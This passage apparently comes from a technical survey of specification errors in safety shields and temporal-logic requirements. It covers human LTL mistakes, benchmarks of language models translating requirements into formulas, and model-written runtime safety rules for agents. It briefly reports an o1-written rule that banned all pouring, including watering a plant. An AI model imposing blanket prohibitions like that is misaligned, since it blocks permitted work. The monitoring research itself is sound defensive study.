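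One participant imagined a robot that was trying to get caught and checked whether the rules would prevent it. This is a good way to check a shield's property, because nobody can rely on the shield to prevent what the property allows. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to look for such cases, and suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who already look for them in their work.

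The bias towards approval did not reappear as a significant effect. The experiment's rules may have weakened it, since two of the three groups needed three runs to approve a specification but only one to reject it. The 2023 experiment is strong evidence for the bias, but the bias may depend on how the task is set up.

### Teaching and practice

Experience with LTL reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested four more groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The first three groups in the table worked mainly on a version of LTL for runs that end, as a robot's mission does. The last two rows come from one US embedded systems class, which answered one set of questions after reading about standard LTL in a textbook and another after a lecture.

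| Group | Wrong when judging runs | Wrong when describing formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| UK students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| US novices, textbook only | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| US novices, with a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Participants at the symposium, which was about this logic, still got a third of their formulas wrong. Some were rushed because they had 15 minutes on the first day. The novices improved only slightly at writing formulas, but their second set of questions was harder, so they may have learned more than the figures suggest.

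People also made mistakes specific to runs that end. The last step has no next step, so X p is false there whatever p is. The clause G(open → X close) would forbid an open valve at the last step of a mission, which the writer may not have intended. A variant called "weak next" is always true at the last step, and people often chose the wrong operator.

Novices also read repeated X operators as covering a whole stretch of time. Eleven answers used G(¬XXX red) to say that the red light cannot stay on for three states in a row, but this formula bans the light from the fourth state onwards. If a shield enforced such a formula for a pump, the designers would soon notice that the pump never ran.

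The UK students of 2023 did best. After one lecture, they answered 92 per cent of the original study's questions on standard LTL correctly. The US students of 2021 had had four lectures, a lab session and two assignments, but they could have scored at most 82 per cent on that mix of questions, even if they had judged every run correctly. The UK students were in their final year or on a master's course and had chosen a class on synthesizing programs from temporal logic. Their background may explain the difference as well as the teaching does.

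Researchers have since built the LTL Tutor, practice software described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025). Its multiple-choice questions take their wrong options from known misconceptions. To test for a missing G, for example, it removes a G from the correct formula and offers the result as an answer. A learner who picks it sees a run on which the two formulas differ, and after five wrong answers the program explains the misconception that best fits them. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23 per cent of them wrongly. The most common error was again leaving out or assuming a G, which accounted for 29 per cent of the wrong answers.

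These totals do not show whether the tutor teaches people anything. In a talk in March 2026, Prasad and colleagues presented a model that uses the student's identity, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions already answered to predict the chance of a correct answer. Such a model can detect improvement with practice, but without a control group it cannot separate the effect of the tutor from that of the course the student is taking. In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) describe the design of a browser game in which players cast spells by making temporal formulas true, but they do not measure what players learn.

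The clearest gain so far came when people judged example runs instead of working with formulas. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), people accepted or rejected runs while a program worked out which of several candidate formulas fitted their choices. Novices using this method were as accurate as participants trained in LTL. They typically classified 8 to 13 runs, depending on the number of candidates. The program chose runs on which the candidate formulas disagreed, whereas Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think of their own example runs and could stay with ones that looked fine.

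### From surveys to engineering projects

An engineer who specifies a real shield has advantages that the participants in these experiments lacked. Most participants were students or members of the public, they spent at most an hour or two on the task, and they worked on puzzles about lights or flags. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to people who check real robots, and note that everyone in their experiment was new to the task.

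The lack of tools probably matters most. The 2021 students could check a formula's syntax but were told not to check its meaning. An engineer can simulate the shielded system, and would notice a missing G if the tank overflowed in the first minute. The "exactly once" error would also show up if the agent happened to release a second load during the test.

Tools help less when the engineer's expectations contain the same mistake as the formula. Greenman and colleagues warn that a system and its specification can be wrong in the same way, so a checker finds no counterexample. A shield always agrees with its formula, so a person has to notice the mistake. The engineer may not be looking at the right moment, since nothing prompts them to check when a valve is allowed to open at 90 litres instead of 88.

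Domain knowledge can help or hurt. Someone who has run a pumping station will think of hazards that a student would miss. But Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and others on Z, another specification language, in which trained computer scientists reasoned less logically when a formula referred to familiar things. They relied on what they knew about those things instead of on what the formula required. An engineer who knows that the valve must never wear out could likewise read that protection into a clause that does not provide it.

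## Tests of language models that write specifications

The people in these experiments made the most mistakes when translating English into LTL. Language models can do this translation instead, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how often their formulas are correct. But translation helps only if somebody has stated the requirement. If nobody thought of valve wear, the model would have to propose the hazard itself, and a high translation score is not evidence that it can.

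### How researchers score a formula

In the simplest set-up, the prompt contains the requirement in English, the permitted operators and sometimes the names of the labels, and the model returns a formula. Few-shot prompts also include some solved examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

A parser can check whether the model's output is a well-formed formula. To check its meaning, researchers usually compare the output φ with a reference formula ψ. A software library for LTL, such as Spot, can test whether any trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. If none does, the two formulas are logically equivalent, even if they are written differently. If there is no reference, or if several formulas would be acceptable, experts judge the output by hand.

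Some studies also measure how similar the two formulas are as text, which can be misleading. In the mine pump example, the pump must be off in the step after methane appears:

```
Reference:    G(methane → X ¬pump)
Translation:  G(methane → X pump)
```

The translation lacks only one of the reference's eight symbols, but it requires the pump to run in methane. Synthesis would not reveal the mistake, because the reversed clause no longer conflicts with the high-water guarantee, which also requires the pump to run. By contrast, G ¬(methane ∧ X pump) means the same as the reference, although it looks quite different.

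Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, where they gave 112 requirements from two aerospace systems to GPT-4o. With a zero-shot prompt, its formulas scored 0.76 out of 1 on BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, but two experts judged that only 43.8 per cent of them had the right meaning.

Logical equivalence is a better test, but it assumes that the reference formula is the only correct reading of a sentence. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) points out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at some unspecified later time. The choice matters for a shield because the last reading is a liveness property.

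*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) audited four datasets used in earlier studies. In one, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training data. In two others, 60 items (31 per cent) were ambiguous about timing. For example, an instruction to go first to one place and then to another may or may not forbid visiting the second place before the first. The reference answers consistently allowed it, so a model that took "first" literally was marked wrong.

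### Generated sentences and real requirements

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. A program generated random formulas and turned them into stilted English by fixed rules, and three language models then paraphrased the sentences. The score is the share of outputs equivalent to the original formula, as checked with Spot.

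| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English sentence made little difference. The best predictor of accuracy was the size of the smallest automaton the researchers could build for the formula. An increase of one standard deviation in that size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half, with the other measures held constant.

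Random formulas with up to 80 operators and labels are more complex than most safety properties, so these figures probably understate how well the models would translate a simple clause about a water level. The paraphrases also caused errors. People checked the sentences on which all the models failed and rewrote 29.3 per cent of the paraphrases, which raised the average zero-shot score by about 9 percentage points.

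Some of the remaining errors may come from a difference in convention. One solved example in the few-shot prompt pairs "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" with the formula prop_1 → G prop_2. That formula applies only if prop_1 holds at the start. Many readers would take the sentence as a rule for every moment and write G(prop_1 → G prop_2). If the test sentences follow the same convention as the example, a model that adds the outer G gets no credit.

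Bayat and colleagues also turned some of the sentences into instructions for a two-wheeled robot that moves among coloured regions. Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4 per cent of these instructions into correct formulas. The researchers' synthesis software produced a controller for 97.3 per cent of the correct formulas it supports, and every controller satisfied its formula. They did not measure what the robot would have done with the wrong formulas.

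Requirements from real projects are less complicated but often vaguer. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tests six models on 15 requirements from seven public software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, and Newcomb and Ochoa judged all 450 formulas by hand.

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in five |
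|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The last column matters only if someone can pick out the correct formula. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore consider the single-attempt rate more relevant for industry, where few developers know temporal logic. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there are only 15 requirements.

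People who check formulas by hand also miss mistakes. For one easy requirement, Newcomb and Ochoa accepted all 30 formulas, including (f ∨ ¬a) → X e from GPT 5.2. This formula has no G, so it applies only at start-up. It would be right if the requirement concerned only start-up, but if the requirement is a standing rule, a shield using this formula would have almost nothing to enforce.

### Permission and exclusion

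Two of the 15 requirements produced about 40 per cent of the wrong formulas. One of them allows manual override of an automatic control mode except under two special conditions. Only 17 per cent of the attempts were correct, and many had the implication the wrong way round. GPT 5-mini, for example, wrote:

```
G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)
```

Here a means that automatic control is on, e and h are the two special conditions, and p means that override is permitted. The implication is vacuously true when e or h holds, so the formula requires that override be permitted under normal conditions but does not forbid permitting it under the special ones. Leaving aside the one-step delay, the exclusion needs an implication in the other direction, G(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)). A shield computed from GPT 5-mini's formula would not prevent override when e or h holds, although the requirement forbids it then.

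Under the other requirement, only the user who started a call can talk and everyone else can only listen. The models got this right in 27 per cent of attempts. They often wrote a clause about the talker and omitted the listeners, or the reverse. Requirements with an explicit trigger and response were much easier, even long ones. The models had a perfect score on one that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard, about retrying a failed connection until one of several conditions occurs.

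This pattern is worrying for safety specifications, because many of them are prohibitions with exceptions. The most common fault in the wrong formulas was a missing part of the requirement (32 cases), followed by badly defined labels (29) and formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated (23). Some formulas had several faults.

### Intermediate representations and symbolic checks

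Ma and colleagues found that GPT-4o identified 98.5 per cent of the basic facts in the aerospace requirements but often combined them wrongly. For example, it treated "unless" as "not" when the requirement meant "until". They therefore had the model write a tree instead of a formula. The outer layers hold the time scope and operating mode, and the inner layers hold the logical relations and individual facts. A program checks the tree and converts it into LTL by fixed rules.

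Building the tree in stages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 43.8 to 88.4 per cent and DeepSeek-V3's from 34.8 to 86.6 per cent. GPT-4o reached only 58.9 per cent when asked for the whole tree at once, so working in stages accounts for much of the gain. The remaining errors came mainly from vague wording. For example, the model translated "as soon as possible" as F ("eventually"), but the engineers meant the next step. Both models are now old, and newer ones may gain less from such a structure.

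Symbolic checks can reject formulas that are certainly useless, but they can't identify the right one. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained the language model Flan-T5-XL as a translator on more than 200,000 examples. They rewarded it for formulas that parse and that some traces satisfy and others violate. The reversed methane clause would have earned the full reward. In the final tests, 86 per cent of the outputs passed the satisfiability check, but only 28 per cent were equivalent to the reference formula.

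Small models also get the syntax right more often than the meaning. Andresel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on 70 requirements and found that, without any aids, it wrote valid syntax for 95.7 per cent and captured the right meaning for 68.5 per cent. Their tool adds similar solved examples to the prompt, restricts the output to valid LTL and checks whether the formulas contradict each other. This check would catch two clauses that require a valve to be both open and shut, but not a wrong clause that is consistent with the others.

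Saha and colleagues use disagreement between models to find errors of meaning. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each propose two formulas. A program converts these into automata and finds short runs that some of the formulas allow and others forbid. Kimi K2.5 judges whether each run fits the English text, and the models revise their formulas until they largely agree. On a set of robot instructions, this method reached 96.4 per cent accuracy without the ambiguous items and 87.8 per cent with them. The same models with an ordinary few-shot prompt scored 93.4 and 86.2 per cent, so most of the accuracy came from the models themselves.

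The same researchers then applied the method to 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words each. The four initial formulas had the same meaning for a quarter of the sections, compared with 87 per cent of the robot instructions. No reference formulas existed, so for each final formula the researchers took a shortest run that it forbids and asked people whether the law forbids that run too. The reviewers said it did for 89 of the 106 formulas they checked.

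This check can reveal a needless restriction but not an unguarded hazard, because nobody examined the runs that the formulas allow. One formula that Saha and colleagues present as a success uses F ("eventually") to express the duty to pull over for an emergency vehicle as quickly as traffic permits. A driver who blocks an ambulance until the last step of the trip and then pulls over satisfies the formula.

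The main limitation was missing labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had drawn up a list of 352 labels from the text of the law, but the list omitted many distances, speeds and place names. A section that lists several kinds of aggressive driving became G(¬aggressive_driving), so whoever programs the label has to decide what counts as aggressive.

### Translators that may abstain

A translator that returns a formula for every sentence gives no sign of which ones to trust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, add a step that either accepts the formula or withholds it. It works with any translator and needs only the translator's outputs:

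1. The model translates the same instruction five times. The first score is the share of these translations that fall outside the largest group of equivalent formulas. If four of the five agree, it is 0.2.
2. A language model turns the proposed formula back into English without seeing the instruction. Another model compares the result with the instruction for logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The second score is the degree of disagreement, from 0 to 1.
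3. The average of the two scores measures how suspicious the formula is.
4. The researchers compute this average for n calibration instructions whose correct formulas they know. For any threshold τ, let E(τ) be the number of wrong formulas that score τ or less. They choose the highest τ for which (E(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the permitted error rate.
5. The system accepts a new formula if its score is at most τ and abstains otherwise.

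With 200 calibration instructions and α = 0.1, at most 19 wrong formulas may lie below the threshold, since 20/201 is just under 0.1. This guarantees that the probability of a formula being both accepted and wrong is at most α. The probability is taken over all instructions, including those on which the system abstains, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher.

In tests with signal temporal logic, GPT-5.2 mistranslated 42 to 55 per cent of the instructions, depending on their difficulty. At α = 0.1, which limits wrong formulas that are accepted to 10 per cent of all instructions, the system accepted 34.7 per cent of GPT-5.2's formulas. If it reached that limit, about 29 per cent of the accepted formulas would be wrong (0.1/0.347). In tests with linear temporal logic, GPT-5.2 mistranslated 50 to 65 per cent of the instructions. The system could not accept any formulas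 and stay within the 10 per cent limit, so it abstained every time.

Agreement between repeated translations is, by itself, weak evidence that a formula is correct. In the signal temporal logic tests, 37.5 per cent of the formulas were wrong even when the translations agreed. Back-translation caught some of these errors, but a misreading of an ambiguous instruction may pass both checks.

The guarantee also requires the calibration instructions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. This holds if they are all random draws from the same source. It may fail if engineers calibrate on simple robot commands and then enter requirements for a chemical plant. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on their most complex instructions and tested on moderately complex ones, 15.1 per cent of the formulas were both accepted and wrong, which exceeded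 the 10 per cent limit. A filter for unusual instructions did not reduce this figure, though it helped with most of the other mismatches between calibration and test instructions.

Errors add up across the clauses of a shield's specification. The tank's specification has four clauses, so with α = 0.1 the expected number of wrong clauses accepted could be as high as 0.4. Abstaining is safe only if a person then writes the clause, because otherwise the specification lacks that requirement.

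### Rules for robots and software agents

Two studies applied model-written rules to running agents. The rules serve a similar purpose to LTL formulas but are not written in LTL. In *AgentSpec*, each rule has a triggering action or event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for three kinds of agent. For the code agent and the household robot, the researchers gave o1 a tenth of the risky cases as examples and tested its rules on the rest.

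The rules for the code agent caught 87.3 per cent of the risky programs. Many of the misses involved rules that fitted the examples too closely, such as one that protected only the system files it listed by name. The results for the household robot are harder to interpret because the paper lists 95.6 per cent of the risky cases as caught, but also calls this figure precision and gives a recall of 71.0 per cent. Recall normally means the share of hazards caught, so the rules missed either about 4 or about 29 per cent of the hazards.

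*AgentSpec* also describes individual faults in the robot's rules. A rule about lighted candles did not check whether the robot was holding one, and another did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. A rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant. In the driving test, o1 wrote six rules for six traffic requirements, which prevented five of eight violations. The three failures came from the rules for two requirements, one about traffic lights and the other about the speed limit described earlier.

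*AIR* (2026) tests rules that detect an incident after it happens and then try to contain the damage. People wrote one set of rules and GPT-5 wrote another, which the researchers used without correction. GPT-5 also ran the agents. The table shows how many incidents each set missed, calculated from the published detection results.

| Agent | Missed by people's rules | Missed by GPT-5's rules |
|---|---|---|
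| Code agent | 25 of 567 (4%) | 86 of 557 (15%) |
| Household robot | 0 of 143 | 6 of 149 (4%) |
| Web browser agent | 3 of 47 (6%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |

The two sets of rules were tested on separate runs, so the incidents were not identical. The paper attributes some of the misses by people's rules to code that did not contain the intended flaw, which may also explain some of GPT-5's misses.

*AIR* does not report how many of GPT-5's 70 rules were faulty. It mentions rules that were too narrow, such as one that covered metal forks in microwaves but not other metal objects, and rules too abstract to identify a specific danger. Some rules required impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Rules written by people raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the paper gives no such figure for GPT-5's rules.

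### Hazards that nobody stated

In both studies, people had already identified the hazards. *AgentSpec* summarized ten safety guidelines for the household robot, and in *AIR*, GPT-5 received the risk categories and sample tasks. The detection rates therefore measure how well a model can turn a known danger into a working rule, not whether it would have thought of the danger itself. *AgentSpec* suggests that a model could also write the guidelines, but does not test this.

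*AIR* tests rules that an agent writes after an incident to prevent a repeat. When GPT-5 had also written the detection rules, these new rules were effective in about 90 per cent of cases. But the agent writes a new rule only after an existing one has detected an incident, so an unforeseen kind of harm would not lead to a new rule. The warnings in Gallego's grid worlds had the same limitation.

The existing data would allow a more direct test. The household tasks fall into ten hazard categories, including fire, electric shock and slipping. Researchers could remove every mention of slipping from the guidelines and examples, ask a model for a complete set of rules, and count how many slipping hazards the rules catch. They could repeat this for each category, preferably with new tasks the model cannot have seen in training. They would also have to run the safe tasks, because a model could catch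 every hazard by forbidding nearly everything, as o1 did with pouring.

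## Specification errors found in industrial and deployed systems

There is little public record of shielded learning agents being deployed. The nearest evidence comes from other systems for which engineers wrote formal requirements, such as processors, databases, aircraft warning systems, robots and cars. None of these systems uses a shield computed from its specification, so the findings apply only partly to shielded agents.

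### Vacuous formulas at IBM

Hardware companies were early users of model checking. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2001) reports that at IBM, typically 20 per cent of formulas held vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. These vacuous results always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

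The 20 per cent is a rule of thumb for how many formulas pass vacuously, and some of those formulas can be correct. For example, if a formula requires a memory chip to answer every request, and a design fault stops requests from ever reaching the chip, the formula is right and its vacuous pass exposes the fault. The figure also leaves out wrong formulas that pass non-vacuously, such as one that allows the chip ten cycles to answer when the engineers meant five.

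Shield designers write the same kinds of formulas and environment models, so they probably make similar mistakes. Synthesis tools don't detect vacuous clauses, as we saw with the tank's mistyped label, so designers have to run a vacuity check themselves.

### Databases with machine-checked proofs

A distributed system spreads its work over several servers, which have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or a server crashes. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are three research systems with machine-checked proofs of correctness. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs across the three systems by reading the code and testing it with faulty networks and disks.

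| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | No requirement to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read always returns a whole request |
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

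The search for protocol bugs alone took more than eight months, so the zero in the last row is good evidence that the proofs worked. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system.

One of the two specification bugs was an omission in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and if the message is "add 1 to the counter", the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

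IronFleet's developers did not accept that this was a bug. They had known about the gap and pointed out that the application running on IronFleet could filter duplicates itself. They also understood linearizability, the property they had proved, as not covering duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect such a library to protect them from duplicates. Since both sides agreed on what the formula allowed, the dispute was about what it was intended to guarantee, which no proof can settle. The developers added a comment to the code saying that the specification does not cover duplicates.

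The other specification bug was a check in a Chapar example program that could never fail. In the program, one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. The check should have confirmed that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. Instead, it tested again whether the post was visible, in a branch that runs only if it is.

Neither of these bugs made the existing servers misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component breaks a verified property only if the code has an error and the specification or verifier has a matching fault that hides it. IronFleet's specification had such a gap, but its programmers knew duplicates were dangerous and had filtered them out anyway.

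Shields lose most of this protection because no programmer writes them separately from the specification. An omission like IronFleet's would therefore be more dangerous in a shield than in IronFleet, unless the agent's training happens to discourage the omitted hazard.

The 11 shim-layer bugs correspond to errors in a shield's environment abstraction or labels. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, so they were much easier to notice than the gaps in the specifications.

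A more recent search for bugs covered implementations of Raft, a protocol that Verdi also uses. According to Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, formal specifications are rarely complete, and the finished code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also credits formal specification with preventing a very large number of bugs.

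### What counted as safe advice in ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS. It advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process with a large penalty for near collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot. They then computed a table that scores every advisory in every situation, so the table resembles a trained agent's policy more than a hand-written program.

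*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compared the system's table of advisories with a formal safety property that prohibits near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers proved at which positions and speeds each advisory prevents a near collision, then checked the advice at all 648.6 billion points of the table. At about 15 billion points, or 2.3 to 2.4 per cent depending on the pilot's reaction time, the table's advice failed the test although another advisory would have passed.

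In one of these cases, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate, and the two will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If both keep their vertical speed, each covers about 1,100 feet vertically in that time, and they pass with roughly 1,000 feet between them. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and the other descends to within 67 feet of its height. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the ACAS X team began to improve those estimates.

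Most of the 15 billion cases were less alarming, because the test assumed that the pilot would follow the advisory forever. The real system can issue a new advisory every second, and often starts with a mild one and strengthens it later if necessary. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore added a second test that accepts an advisory if a later one can still prevent the near collision. The table below shows how many points failed each test under four assumptions about the pilot.

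| Pilot's reaction time | Pilot's freedom to accelerate | Failures if the advisory lasts forever | Failures if a later advisory can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost none | 15.38 billion | 266 million |
| None | High | 15.45 billion | 399 million |
| 5 seconds | Almost none | 14.79 billion | 32 million |
| 5 seconds | High | 15.33 billion | 899 million |

Changing the definition of safe advice reduced the number of failures by a factor of 17 to about 470. The older definition was applied to fewer points, about 196 billion, so the failure rate fell by an even larger factor.

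A low count can also be misleading, because a point counts as a failure only if a better advisory exists. With almost no freedom to accelerate, a slower pilot reduces the failures from 266 million to 32 million, but the number of points from which no advisory passes the test rises from 11.03 billion to 11.64 billion. Some points stop counting as failures because no advisory passes the test there any more.

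The second definition is close to the one a shield uses, which also takes later corrections into account. Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if it fails, which would amount to a post-shield. With the first definition, such a shield would override ACAS X far more often, and many of the replacements would disturb pilots for no benefit. The designers wanted few interruptions as well as few collisions, and a property about distance alone doesn't account for interruptions.

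Both tests also simplify the encounter by assuming that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the computer knows both positions exactly. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) instead lets the other aircraft manoeuvre within fixed limits. Some limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

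The model also assumes that pilots comply with the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A proof that every advisory is safe if followed does not cover cases where a pilot follows the controller instead.

### Robots without a written safety specification

Robot developers often have nothing comparable to the agreed definition of a near collision that the ACAS X researchers could start from. A team at Carnegie Mellon University tested more than 25 autonomous systems over ten years, and for most of them the design documents contained no testable safety specification. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues describe nine of these systems, five proprietary and four open-source, in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*.

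The testers fed the robots' software altered messages, such as ones containing impossible speeds, and watched for crashes. They also checked safety invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a speed limit. Only one of the proprietary systems, an unmanned ground vehicle, came with a concrete safety specification. The testers found 22 of its 27 bugs only because they checked invariants. For the other systems, they worked out invariants from manuals and normal behaviour, and about a third of the bugs they found were violations of these invariants.

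Zizyte and colleagues suspect that the testers missed requirements the developers had in mind but never wrote down. The difference between 81 per cent and a third is weak evidence for this, because the ground vehicle may have had more faults of this kind. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about two of the systems, but the share is near a third either way.

Even a simple speed limit can be checked incorrectly. In ArduPilot, open-source software for drones, a drone's speed along each of the two horizontal axes stayed below the limit while its combined horizontal speed exceeded it. With a limit of 10 metres per second, a drone moving at 8 along each axis passes both checks but flies at √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3. In several systems, a negative speed command also led to violations, probably because the software checked only that the number was below the limit. A robot reversing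 at 20 metres per second has a speed of −20, which would pass such a check against a limit of 10.

These mistakes would carry over directly to a shield. If the label "too fast" tests each axis separately, the clause G(¬too_fast) looks correct and the shield enforces it perfectly, but the drone can exceed the speed limit by about 41 per cent. The lack of written specifications is a more basic obstacle to shielding.

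Developers do not always act on a missing requirement when testers find one. In one case, testers discovered that an assistance robot could hit itself with its arm and told its developers, who did not fix the problem. The robot later hit itself in use, damaging the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

### From traffic law to a formula

The traffic code is a specification for cars, but it was written for people. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators like those of LTL. They drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They note that traffic law is usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence.

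Section 4(1) of the German regulation deals with the distance between vehicles. Maierhofer and colleagues first restated it in plain language. A car must keep far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has a limited time to restore the gap. They then defined each term and combined the terms into a formula, given here with shorter names:

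```
G( (same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3s](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_gap )
```

The operator O[0,3s] means "at some time in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment", so the part in the inner brackets is true at the moment a cut-in begins. The formula requires a safe gap whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start cutting in within the last three seconds.

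The translation required the researchers to make choices, including the three seconds, during which this clause puts no limit on how close the cars may be. They also had to decide when a cut-in begins, and they chose the moment when the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, overlaps the car's own lane and points towards it.

The remaining choices concern the word "safe". The required gap is

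d = v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + v·t

where v is the car's speed, b its strongest braking and t its reaction time, while u and c are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first two terms compare the stopping distances, and the last is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues chose 10 metres per second squared for b, 10.5 for c and 0.3 seconds for t. Other values give quite different gaps when both vehicles travel at 130 km/h:

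| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Values from the paper | 14 metres |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 39 metres |
| Braking of 8 instead of 10 for the car behind | 30 metres |
| Both changes | 56 metres |

All four versions have the same logical structure, so a reader who checks only the operators will approve all of them. But a shield based on the first version would let a car with weaker brakes drive at less than half the distance it needs.

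Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, and only 62.92 per cent kept a safe distance by this formula. Few human drivers react within the 0.3 seconds the formula assumes, so it is lenient by human standards, and many of the drivers were probably following too closely. But compliance rates are a poor test of a formula. All the vehicles vacuously satisfied the rule about leaving a lane free for ambulances in congestion, because the recordings contained no such congestion.

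A slip in the published definition of unnecessary braking had no visible effect on the results either. Another rule prohibits hard braking without a reason. With the details abbreviated, the paper prints:

```
unnecessary_braking ⇔ (acceleration < 0 → hard_without_reason)
Rule: G(¬unnecessary_braking)
```

The arrow in the first line should be "and". As printed, a car that holds its speed satisfies the implication vacuously and therefore counts as braking unnecessarily, so the rule allows only cars that are braking gently all the time. The paper reports that 94.93 per cent of vehicles obeyed the rule, so the researchers' program must have used a different definition. Synthesis from the printed version would reveal the error by failing, since no car can brake forever, but an error that made the rule too lenient would not be revealed this way.

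Few projects cover a whole traffic code. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) surveyed this work in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* and found that researchers often begin with a subset, such as motorway driving or simple junctions, because encoding every rule is so laborious. A shield built from such a subset may miss hazards that the omitted rules cover.

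The rules can also conflict. A driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle, and a shield that enforced both "never cross the line" and "never hit anything" could leave the car with no permitted action. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks" as one answer, which rank the rules so that the car breaks a less important one to keep a more important one. The ranking is then part of the specification and can also be wrong.

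### Harm from a robot that did nothing

Some failures involve hazards that no rule covered. Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one example, a delivery robot stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Hollander suspects that nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. A shield that replaces dangerous actions with "stop" could cause the same harm.

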